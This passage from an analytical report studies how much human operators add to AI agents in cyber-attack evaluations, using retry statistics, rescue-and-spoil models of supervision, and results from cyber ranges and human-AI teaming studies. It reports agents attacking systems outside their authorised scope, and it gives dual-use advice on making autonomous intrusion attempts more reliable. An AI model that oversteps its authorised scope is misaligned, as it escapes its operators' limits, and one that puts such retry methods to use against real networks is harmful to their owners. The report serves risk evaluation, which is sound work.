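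The formula also holds only if a failed run leaves the target unchanged. Evaluators can reset a cyber range, but defenders of a real network may notice the first attempt and block the next. The formula therefore overstates how much retries help against a single monitored company, though an attacker willing to break into any company can try each one once.

### Why averages over targets hide the difference

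Two agents can each succeed in 30% of runs across ten targets and still gain different things from an operator. Agent X succeeds 30% of the time on every target, so five runs on each would compromise about eight of the ten. Agent Y always succeeds on three targets and never on the other seven, so repeated runs would compromise only the same three. If a team of operator and agent succeeds 80% of the time on every target, the operator adds only reliability to Agent X but adds capability to Agent Y on seven targets, even though pA, pHA and the operator's average increment are the same in both cases.

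Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports two kinds of result that differ in this way. The model's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate suite of narrower tasks, it solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The 59% could describe an agent like X or one like Y. The 20 of 22 figure is closer to a ceiling, but it depends on how many attempts the agent got.

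### Failures with a common cause

Even on a single target, retries help less when runs tend to fail together. Suppose half of all possible opening instructions give the agent a 60% chance of success per run and the other half never work. The average is still 30%. But an attacker who picks one instruction at random and reuses it for five runs succeeds only 49% of the time, compared with 83% if the runs were independent, and further runs with the same instruction can't raise that above 50%.

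Tang and colleagues found causes of this kind in the logs of the agents they tested. One agent failed the web challenges because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session, and a retry with the same tool would fail for the same reason. Other agents got stuck in loops, exploring a path that didn't work. Some human competitors also used retries badly, asking the assistant to solve a whole challenge again in the same conversation. That worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. The new attempts weren't independent, because the earlier failed answers stayed in the conversation. People probably also asked again more often on harder challenges, which would lower the success rate.

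Attackers can make retries more independent by giving each run a fresh conversation and a different starting point. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone stayed on one application, SeaCMS. If something about the network leads it there every time, 20 identical runs might all fail. A script could instead start each run on a different application the agent had already discovered. Nobody has tested whether this would have replaced the operators who told the agent to move on.

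### How hard it is to prove that an agent can't succeed

A single unaided success shows that a target is within an agent's capability. In AISI's cloud exercise, an agent working alone found a five-step way to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A security researcher directing a model interactively found the same flaw. If neither effort informed the other, the agent didn't need the researcher to find it.

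Failures never give the same certainty in the other direction. An agent with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is poor for a handful of runs but good for about 30 runs or more.

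| Failed runs, with no successes | 95% upper bound on pA | Runs that might still match an 80% team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 5 | 45% | 3 |
| 10 | 26% | 6 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 17 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 54 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 162 |

The last column is always a little over half of the first. After 100 failures, for example, an evaluator can't rule out that an attacker with 54 runs would do as well as the team. To rule that out for an attacker with 100 runs, the evaluator would need to see 187 failures.

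In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 65% of the teams reached the internal networks. The agent failed its only solo run, which leaves an upper bound of 95% on its success rate. An agent that got inside in only 19% of runs would fail its first run 81% of the time, but given five attempts it would get inside at least once about as often as the teams did. If 65% is the teams' true rate, three failed solo runs would have been enough to show that the teams were more reliable than one run of the agent. It would have taken 29 failed runs to show that the agent couldn't match them in ten attempts.

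Spreading the runs over many targets doesn't solve the problem. If an agent tries each of 20 targets once and fails every time, the upper bound on its average success rate is 14%, but its success rate on any one target could still be as high as 95%.

Sometimes an evaluator can establish that an agent's success rate is zero from how the system works, without repeated runs. One version of PentestGPT in *Big Enough to Break Out* relied on its operator to describe what appeared on screen whenever a step needed a graphical interface. If the agent has no other way to see the screen, then without the operator it can't compromise any target that requires such a step. But a tool that sends screenshots to the model could remove that limit, so the operator is filling in for a missing tool, and an evaluator shouldn't count that as security expertise.

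### A guided retry in a live competition

The competition paper by Tang and colleagues, published in February 2026, comes close to testing whether people can extend the limits of what an agent can do. The 17 challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on difficulty, 7,700 in total. The researchers combined four agents with three Claude models and gave each of the 12 combinations up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time.

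The best combination, a proprietary security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so this score already includes the benefit of some retries.

The agent's developers then revisited the five challenges it had failed. They watched it work, gave it occasional guidance and sometimes changed its environment. With this help it solved two more, which raised its score by 800 points to 5,700 and moved it from second place to first. The two challenges must have been worth 300 and 500 points, so neither was among the hardest.

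Tang and colleagues describe one of the two solutions in detail. The challenge was a program with a graphical interface that revealed the flag when someone entered the right password. The agent's sandbox had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent spent its whole budget trying to fix that. A person with experience in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, made three interventions:

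- told the agent to stop trying to run the program and analyze its code instead
- supplied a file that the agent needed but that a firewall had stopped it from downloading
- prompted it to look at more of the code, where it found the step it had been missing

The agent did the rest. The person plausibly mattered, since the missing display would have hindered every retry. But the study didn't have the agent retry the five challenges without help, so it is unclear how many it would have solved anyway. An agent with a 20% chance per attempt fails three times in a row about half the time. Given three more unaided attempts at each of five such challenges, it would solve 2.4 on average, slightly more than the two that the developers solved. Any agent's results tend to improve when evaluators retest only its failures, because some of those failures were bad luck.

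The study's only operators were the agent's developers, who knew how it behaved and where it had already gone wrong. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer, or an attacker who had bought the product, could add.

Finally, the interventions mixed advice with repairs. Supplying the blocked file took no insight into the challenge, and a different sandbox setup could have included it from the start. To separate the effects of advice and repairs, researchers could run the agent with no help, with repairs only, with advice only and with both. If the agent solved the challenge with repairs alone, the credit would go to the better sandbox.

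Changing the model made a much bigger difference than the guidance did. The same agent scored 1,100 points with Claude Haiku 3.5, 3,800 fewer than with Sonnet 4.5, although it also had smaller budgets with Haiku.

### More compute and newer models in place of an operator

AISI has tested agents working alone on a series of ranges. The results show how far agents can improve without an operator when they get more compute or a newer model. AISI didn't test agents working with an operator, so the results can't show what one would have added.

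Compute here mainly means tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per run improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

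Newer models also got further with the same number of tokens. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's later report on Claude Mythos Preview. None of the seven models completed the attack.

A longer run differs from a retry because the agent keeps what it has learned about the network. An agent that seems unable to compromise a target may therefore only need more tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from its suite of shorter tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, but not at the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who tested only the limited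 agent, with and without an expert, might have credited the expert with an improvement that more tokens could provide.

The table shows how often newer models completed whole ranges without help. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step company attack, "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and "Zero Energy" is the hardened company network that AISI described in December 2026. The last column applies the retry formula to the observed rates.

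| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded | Runs for at least an 80% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Unknown |
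| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 1 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 2 to 24. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could also easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time.

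The Cooling Tower results are better evidence of a change in what the model can do at all. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed that range and got stuck in its ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial ones. A newer version of the same model completed it three times without an operator. Both ranges were small and undefended, the agent started with network access, and setting off a security alert had no consequences.

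Zero Energy was harder, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. They started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

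GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. An operator could therefore raise the success rate on this range by at most about 22 percentage points. Any such gain would be in reliability rather than capability, because the agent can already compromise the target. An operator might still make the attack faster or cheaper.

The test conditions limit how far this conclusion extends. Besides the models' cyber safeguards, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody monitored it or responded to attacks. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

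The setup error mentioned earlier matters most for judging the operator's role. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the externally exposed machines. The test therefore couldn't show whether the models would have needed an operator to get past those machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans separate tests for an attacker who starts outside the network and one who already has a foothold.

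No expert tried the range with GPT-5.6 Sol, so AISI's results don't show that the newer models replaced an expert. AISI says the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It also says a person steering an agent could improve the results, but it didn't measure this.

### A test with equal budgets

To find out whether operators add capability or only reliability, researchers need to give operator-agent teams and the agent alone equal budgets and test both many times on each target.

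Before the trial, the researchers should give both arms the same working environment, including any display, file or network tool a run needs. Each team attempt needs an operator who hasn't seen the target. Both arms get the same limits on tokens and elapsed time per attempt, and within those limits the agent-alone arm can use whatever works best without a person. The researchers can use pilot runs on other targets to choose between one long run, several short ones, and a script that restarts a stalled agent from a different place. Otherwise, the trial would compare the team with an agent that had a needlessly poor setup.

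The researchers then repeat the solo attempts and calculate how often k of them would include at least one success. If the agent succeeded in c of N attempts on a target, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. With 3 successes in 20 attempts, for example, a random selection of five would include at least one success 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that future attempts will vary as the recorded ones did, so the recorded attempts should use several different opening instructions.

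The table gives invented results for three targets. Teams succeed in 8 of 10 attempts on each, and for simplicity the last column uses 80% as their true rate.

| Target | Agent alone | Attempts the agent needs to match the teams | What the operator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 60 | About 5 | Reliability |
| B | 0 of 60 | At least 33, perhaps no number | Capability, for an attacker limited to 32 attempts |
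| C | 1 of 60 | About 96, very uncertain | Reliability, but at a high price |

The trial can show that an attacker limited to 32 or fewer attempts on target B would do worse without an operator, which is enough for many decisions, but it can't show that the agent would never get in alone. On target C, the single success proves that the agent can get in alone, yet an attacker limited to a few attempts would need the operator almost as much as on target B.

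Before the trial, the researchers should choose the largest number of attempts they consider realistic for an attacker and plan enough solo attempts to test a claim at that number. They should also report results for each target separately, which could reveal targets that the agent compromises alone but teams rarely do, where adding an operator makes the result worse.

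## When supervision lowers the agent's performance

An operator can rescue an attempt that would have failed, but can also cause a failure by interfering with an agent that was on course to succeed. A better agent fails less often on its own, which gives the operator fewer chances to help and more chances to cause a failure. An operator who helped an older agent may therefore hold back a newer one.

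In a simple model of this, r is the probability that the operator rescues an attempt the agent would have failed alone. The probability that the operator spoils an attempt in which the agent would have succeeded is h. The team's success rate is then

pHA = pA(1 − h) + (1 − pA)r

Subtracting pA gives the operator's increment, r(1 − pA) − h·pA, which is positive only while

pA < r/(r + h)

With invented values of r = 0.3 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75.

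| Agent alone (pA) | Successes the operator leaves intact | Failures the operator rescues | Team (pHA) | Operator's increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The operator's skills and habits are the same in every row, and only the agent changes. The threshold depends on the ratio of r to h. To break even with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time alone, an operator must be nine times as likely to rescue a failing attempt as to spoil a succeeding one.

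In practice, r and h may change as the agent improves. A better agent's remaining failures are probably harder to fix, which lowers r. If r falls to 0.1 while h stays at 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.5. But operators may also learn to leave a good agent alone, which lowers h. If h falls to 0.02 while r stays at 0.3, the threshold rises to about 0.94.

The solo and team success rates on one target aren't enough to determine both r, the share of the agent's failures that the operator rescues, and h, the share of its successes that the operator spoils. If the agent alone succeeds in 50% of attempts and the team in 60%, the operator might rescue 20% of failures and spoil no successes, or rescue 60% of failures and spoil 40% of successes. The first operator never lowers the agent's performance, however good the agent is, while the second lowers it once the agent's solo success rate, pA, exceeds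 0.6. Measuring both rates on targets of different difficulty can separate r from h. Suppose the team succeeds in 42% of attempts on a target where the agent alone succeeds in 20%, and in 84% on a target where the agent alone succeeds in 90%. Only r = 0.3 and h = 0.1 fit both results, assuming r and h are the same on both targets.

A more direct method is to copy the cyber range and the agent's conversation when an operator intervenes, then let several copies continue without the intervention.

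Rescues can greatly raise a weak agent's success rate. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, includes tests in which a person could take over. On one level of tasks in the code editor VSCode, the model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 6.7% of the time alone and 66.7% with a person ready to step in. This means r must have been between 0.64 and 0.71, whatever the value of h. GPT-5, the stronger model in the test, gained less. Both models gained little when the person could help only at the agent's request, because the agents rarely requested help. The people did part of the work by hand, so r also reflects their own skill with the software.

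### How operators spoil runs

The simplest way to spoil a run is to keep the agent waiting. Scaffolds often ask for approval before the agent acts, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five it tested wait indefinitely for an answer. If the scaffold instead refuses automatically after a time limit, the agent can keep working, but the refusal has replaced the person's decision and may have blocked a step that the attack needed.

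In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 614 of the 1,131 interventions were responses to something the agent had reported or requested, about 31 per team. If the agent waited three minutes each time (an invented figure), it lost 92 minutes, almost a fifth of the eight hours. A run that would have succeeded in the last hour would fail. If the trial limited tokens instead of time, the same delays would not hurt the agent's performance, so h depends partly on the trial's rules.

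Operators can also send the agent the wrong way. Yu and colleagues counted 243 interventions that restricted or stopped what the agent was doing, and the agent switched to a different path after 44% of them. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned paths would have worked. Evaluators who judge supervision by reading transcripts will tend to overrate it, because they can see when a hint gets a stalled agent moving again but not when an intervention prevents a break-in that would otherwise have succeeded.

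Stopping a run early lowers the agent's performance only if the agent would otherwise have continued and succeeded. A13, the participant who accepted the agent's report that no options remained, may have missed a chance to rescue the run, but an agent working alone might have stopped at the same point. The clearer case is an operator who ends a slow attack that was about to work. *Big Enough to Break Out* limits this risk with a fixed rule for its human-operated system. The operator stops any command after 30 minutes, and may stop it sooner only if the command's output shows a sustained pattern of failure, regardless of how promising the strategy seems.

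Finally, an operator can handicap the agent from the start with a poor prompt or by leaving out information it needs.

### Prompting as a bottleneck in a live competition

Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompts and missing context limited how many challenges people solved in their university contest more than the models' reasoning did. They analysed 2,299 chat messages from 38 participants. Before the contest, 61% of the people surveyed expected to refine answers with the AI, but the most common approach during the contest was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

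Many participants did little more than pass text between the assistant and their computer. They typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. A person working this way adds little judgment but can still leave out useful information. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, while a lower-scoring team passed on its output with much less context. If the first prompt left out something important, people could spend a long time on an approach that could not work. Clumsy wording also triggered the models' safeguards, mostly for novices, as when somebody asked outright for a target's social security number.

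The autonomous agents wrote their own prompts and ran their own commands, using the same three Claude models that the assistant offered. The best agent would have placed second among the human teams, and two others would have placed third and fifth. The best agent ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model usage.

The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence that people held the AI back. The agents that did best could work directly in a terminal and install tools as needed, while participants used a chat assistant. The agents also attempted each challenge repeatedly, which favored them. Only 41 of the 95 contestants joined the study that provided the assistant, so some of the teams the agents beat may not have used it. Agents pursued hopeless approaches too, and the best one solved two more challenges once its developers guided it.

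The result is therefore strongest as evidence about setups in which the model reaches the terminal through a person. It is weaker evidence about an operator who watches an agent work and steps in occasionally.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Many more experiments have compared people, AI and human-AI teams on tasks unrelated to security. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a successor to their 2024 meta-analysis, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the data. The new analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. As of October 26, 2026, it included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

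Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team against human alone | +0.64 (370 effects) | +0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |
| 95% interval for the last comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

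In both analyses, human-AI teams did better than people working alone but worse than whichever of the human or AI did better alone. The intervals for the two losses overlap, so the analyses don't establish that the loss has grown. Only 54 of the experiments behind the 2026 comparison with the better member measured the AI alone, while 451 experiments were behind the comparison with people alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

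Results varied widely around these averages. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the most important factor was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed both members when the human was better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The rescue-and-spoil model predicts this pattern, since a stronger AI leaves less to rescue. Teams also did worse than their better member on tasks that involved choosing among options or giving a number (−0.27), but not on tasks that involved producing open-ended content (+0.19, with an interval that includes zero).

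The 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's results more when the AI was stronger than the person. Results were better against both benchmarks when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, though in 2024 they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because the factors overlap across studies and the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

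The operator's increment is more relevant to supervision than the comparison with the better member. In the 2024 analysis, it averaged +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Adding a person to the AI therefore did not lower performance on average across those experiments, but it did where the AI alone outperformed the person.

These results apply only loosely to intrusions. In most of the 2024 experiments, the person made the final decision, so overruling a correct answer immediately turned a success into a failure. In an intrusion, an operator can't overrule a flag that has already been captured. The operator does harm by using up time or redirecting the agent, and the agent may be able to recover. Intrusions also include targets that neither the operator nor the agent can compromise alone, and the 2024 analysis leaves out tasks of this kind. The meta-analyses are a good reason to test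 the agent alone, but not a basis for predicting how much an operator would lower its performance.

Agents that operate a computer are more like intrusion agents, because they also act through tools over many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reviews tests of systems that let people steer the agent, such as CowPilot and Magentic-UI, and reports that these systems did better than full autonomy. In one of these studies, communication problems increased the number of steps when simulated users worked with the agent. The review also says that agents of the time had substantial deficiencies, and under the model, operators should help weak agents most.

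### Why people can make good information worse

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* proves that a person who knows something the AI doesn't can always improve on its answer if they combine the two sources of information perfectly. It also shows how an ordinary mistake can lead that person to make the answer worse.

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose an operator reads a scan and suspects that one server is the way in. The agent has read the same scan and recommends the same server. The operator takes this as independent confirmation and becomes too confident, although the agreement adds little new evidence.

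In the paper's mathematical model, the person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The precision of each one's information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher is better. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If τ0 is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τH the person's and τA the AI's, the expected squared errors are

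Human alone: 1/(τ0 + τH)

AI alone: 1/(τ0 + τA)

Human with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The last term penalizes overlap. In the table, τ0 and τH are 1, λ is 0.25, and the AI's precision varies.

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, ignoring the overlap | Human with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
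| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

In the first two rows, the person and the AI together do better than either one alone, even though the person ignores the overlap in what they know. In the third, the person still knows things that the AI doesn't, and combining the information correctly would still improve slightly on the AI alone. But that possible gain is now smaller than the loss from ignoring the overlap, so the two together do worse than the AI alone. This starts to happen at a precision of about 2.56.

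When the overlap λ is above 0.5, a weak AI makes the person's estimate worse than it would be without AI. Above 0.75, for these values of τ0 and τH, the pair never beats its better member, however precise the AI is.

If people keep making the same mistake, a sufficiently good AI always does better alone. The remedy is to give the operator different evidence or a different job. An operator who knows how the target company works adds more than one who rereads the agent's scans, which may partly explain why dividing the work was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

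The model covers a single estimate, but an intrusion is a long series of actions. The model also leaves out time. An operator who weighed all the evidence correctly could still spoil a run by taking too long to answer.

### Noise in the better-member benchmark

Comparing a team with the better of its two members can make a harmless operator look harmful. Suppose the operator alone, the agent alone and the team all have a true success rate of 50%, and each condition gets 20 attempts. One of the two solo rates will usually come out higher by chance. An evaluator who uses the higher rate as the benchmark will find, on average, that the team falls about 6 percentage points short.

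Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in experiments where a company tests several options and adopts the best performer. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the larger of the two is biased upward. If the true rates are equal and the estimates are independent and roughly normal, the bias is

√((s1² + s2²) / 2π)

where s1 and s2 are the two standard errors. With 20 attempts at a 50% success rate, each standard error is 0.112, which gives 0.063. With 100 attempts per condition, the bias falls to 2.8 points. It also shrinks quickly when one member is clearly better. If the true solo rates are 40% and 60%, the bias with 20 attempts each is only about 0.7 points.

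Testing many agents and using the best one as the benchmark makes the problem worse. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper bound on the bias for any number of options and notes that the bias is particularly large when their true means are close. If 12 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and get 20 attempts, the top scorer will appear about 18 percentage points better than it is, on average. Tang and colleagues also tested 12 combinations of agent and model, so luck may partly explain the winner's exact rank. Luck is a less likely explanation for the finding that three of the combinations would have placed in the top five.

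Both meta-analyses compare the team with whichever member scored higher in each experiment, so they have this bias too. It is unlikely to account for the whole loss, because with 50 people in each group and two equally good members, it would be about 0.08 on the g scale, compared with the reported −0.35. It also can't explain why teams gained when the human was better and lost when the AI was better, because it pushes both results toward a loss.

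One correction is cross-fitting. The evaluator uses half the attempts to decide which member is better and the other half to estimate that member's success rate, then swaps the halves and averages the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate worked best when they were very different.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether supervision helps doesn't have to pick the best performer. They can avoid the problem by comparing the team with the agent alone, as long as the agent wasn't chosen based on the same results.

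### When a lower score is the price of staying in scope

An operator may deliberately lower an agent's score by keeping it away from systems it has no permission to attack. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the average team scored about 10 points less than the agent alone but took about 48 fewer out-of-scope actions. If the scoring had deducted more than 0.21 points for each such action, the average team would have outscored the agent. That penalty is small compared with the 2 points earned for even a low-severity finding. However, the comparison rests on a single run of the agent.

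Scope becomes a bigger concern as people hand over more of the work. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 43% of those who mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan the rest listed the model going out of scope among their most frequent problems. The share was 26% or less for every other way of working. One respondent explained that the scope limits can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation.

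The definition of success can include staying in scope. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 90% of attempts but goes out of scope in a third of those successes. If only authorized successes count, pA is 0.60. With r = 0.3 and h = 0.1 under both definitions, the operator lowers the success rate from 90% to 84% when every break-in counts, but raises it from 60% to 66% when only authorized ones do.

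Which definition to use depends on the purpose of the test. A company hiring a penetration tester wants only authorized successes. A criminal has no authorized scope, so an evaluator estimating the danger from misuse should count every break-in.

Rare but serious errors can also be hidden in averages. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate overall, provided the person prevents some of the most harmful mistakes. They suggest measures that weight each type of error by its expected harm. In an intrusion test, crashing a hospital's live systems would deserve far more weight than missing a minor weakness.

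### An old supervised system against a new autonomous one

Readers could easily mistake the results of the two PentestGPT versions in *Big Enough to Break Out* for evidence that supervision lowers the agent's performance. The table shows how many runs without the added memory component solved each of three practice machines.

| Target | Older version, with a person (Kimi K2.5) | Newer version, autonomous (Claude Opus 4.8) |
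|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

But the operator in the older version didn't supervise the model. They ran the commands it proposed and returned the output, and the study's rules didn't allow them to choose actions, correct the model or change its plan. Apart from copying errors and delays, both r and h were close to zero by design. The gap could come from any other difference between the versions, such as the model used.

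Real supervision might have helped in some of the failed runs. On Bob, the older version completed 7 of 14 subtasks and then spent about six rounds on variations of one approach that wasn't working. In one run on Tr0ll, it overlooked the correct password and spent about ten rounds guessing others. An operator allowed to intervene could have told it to try something else.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, but it compares software rather than levels of supervision. It tests specialized penetration-testing systems against ordinary coding agents and matches the underlying model as closely as possible, so that a difference in score reflects the specialized design more than the model.

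A trial of supervision could use three conditions with the same agent. In the first, the agent runs its own commands. In the second, a person runs exactly the commands that the agent proposes, as in the older PentestGPT. In the third, the person runs the commands but may redirect the agent, correct it or stop it. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much performance is lost by passing every command through a person, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the person's judgment.

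## How operator expertise changes the result

The rescue-and-spoil model used the same r and h for every operator, but an expert probably rescues more failing attempts than a novice. Expertise can be a moderator, a variable that changes the size of an effect, for both the AI uplift and the operator's increment, and it can increase one while reducing the other. In this invented example, the agent alone succeeds in 35% of attempts.

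| Operator | Human alone | Team | AI uplift | Operator's increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.25 |

The agent adds more to the novice, but the expert adds more to the agent. Since the agent's solo rate is the same in both rows, the increments differ by exactly as much as the team rates do, 15 points. The uplifts also depend on how far apart the two people were without the agent:

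expert's uplift − novice's uplift = gap between teams − gap between people alone = 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20

An agent causes **skill levelling** when it narrows the gap between experts and novices, and **skill amplification** when it widens it. Experts can still be ahead after levelling, as they are here, so even if novices gained the most, they haven't necessarily become as dangerous as experts.

Whether an agent widens or narrows the gap between novices and experts also depends on the scale used to measure it. If an agent raises the success rate of novices from 2% to 10% and that of experts from 20% to 50%, the gap grows from 18 to 40 percentage points, but experts go from being ten times as likely to succeed as novices to five times as likely.

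### Security knowledge and skill at directing AI

Operators can be expert in security or in directing AI. Security knowledge lets them recognize a promising weakness or a false result. Skill at directing AI lets them supply the right context, break up a task and notice when the agent is repeating itself. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, A19 drew on security experience to notice that an exploit was taking too long, while A12 needed very little of it to tell a stalled agent to keep looking.

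Yu and colleagues used their grades of security experience to pair people, not to compare tiers. Tang and colleagues asked participants about both security and AI expertise. They combined participants' ratings of their own skill in each type of challenge into a security score, and measured AI expertise by how many security challenges participants had previously solved with AI, counting more than five as high. The AI measure also partly reflects security expertise, because anyone who has solved that many security challenges has probably learned some security.

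Among people with little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Among people low on both, 85% solved at most one challenge, as did two of the three people who knew security but had little experience with AI. The highest scorers generally had both security knowledge and AI expertise.

Tang and colleagues conclude that AI skill may partly make up for missing security knowledge, but the groups were small. The first group's percentages are consistent with 11 people, and a result of two out of three is compatible with a true share from 9% to 99%. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much AI added for each kind of person.

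The chat logs give some idea of what AI skill involves. People with more AI expertise used deliberate prompting techniques more often, such as working through a challenge in logical steps. They succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for people with less expertise. Higher-scoring teams handed whole challenges to the AI early on, possibly to collect the easy points, and later broke their tasks into smaller parts. Lower-scoring teams instead delegated more as the contest went on. One participant with no experience in any type of challenge repeatedly asked the AI for information and used the answers in later requests. That person solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

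Anthropic analysed people misusing its models and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. But it could analyse only the misuse it detected, and experts may be better at avoiding detection.

### Random assignment within skill tiers

The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues provides more direct evidence because it randomly assigned AI access and reported results by skill level. AISI wanted to know about attackers less skilled than expert researchers, so the trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The AI arm used chatbots running models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

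On the easiest of the three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. This suggests that AI narrows the gap between the two groups, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

A rough calculation shows that the 13-point difference between 18 and 5 establishes little. If we assume that the 157 participants were split evenly across the two tiers and two arms, and that about 30% of each group completed the chain, the difference has a 95% interval from about −16 to +42 points. That range includes strong levelling, no moderation and some amplification.

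The harder chains can't show whether expertise changes the effect of AI, because nearly everyone failed them with or without it. A target can show this only if operators in both expertise tiers have some chance of success and room to improve.

Random assignment justifies crediting the AI with the gain within each tier. It gives weaker support for attributing a difference between the tiers to expertise, because expertise was not randomly assigned. Novices may also differ from technical participants in motivation or in experience with chatbots, and either could explain the difference.

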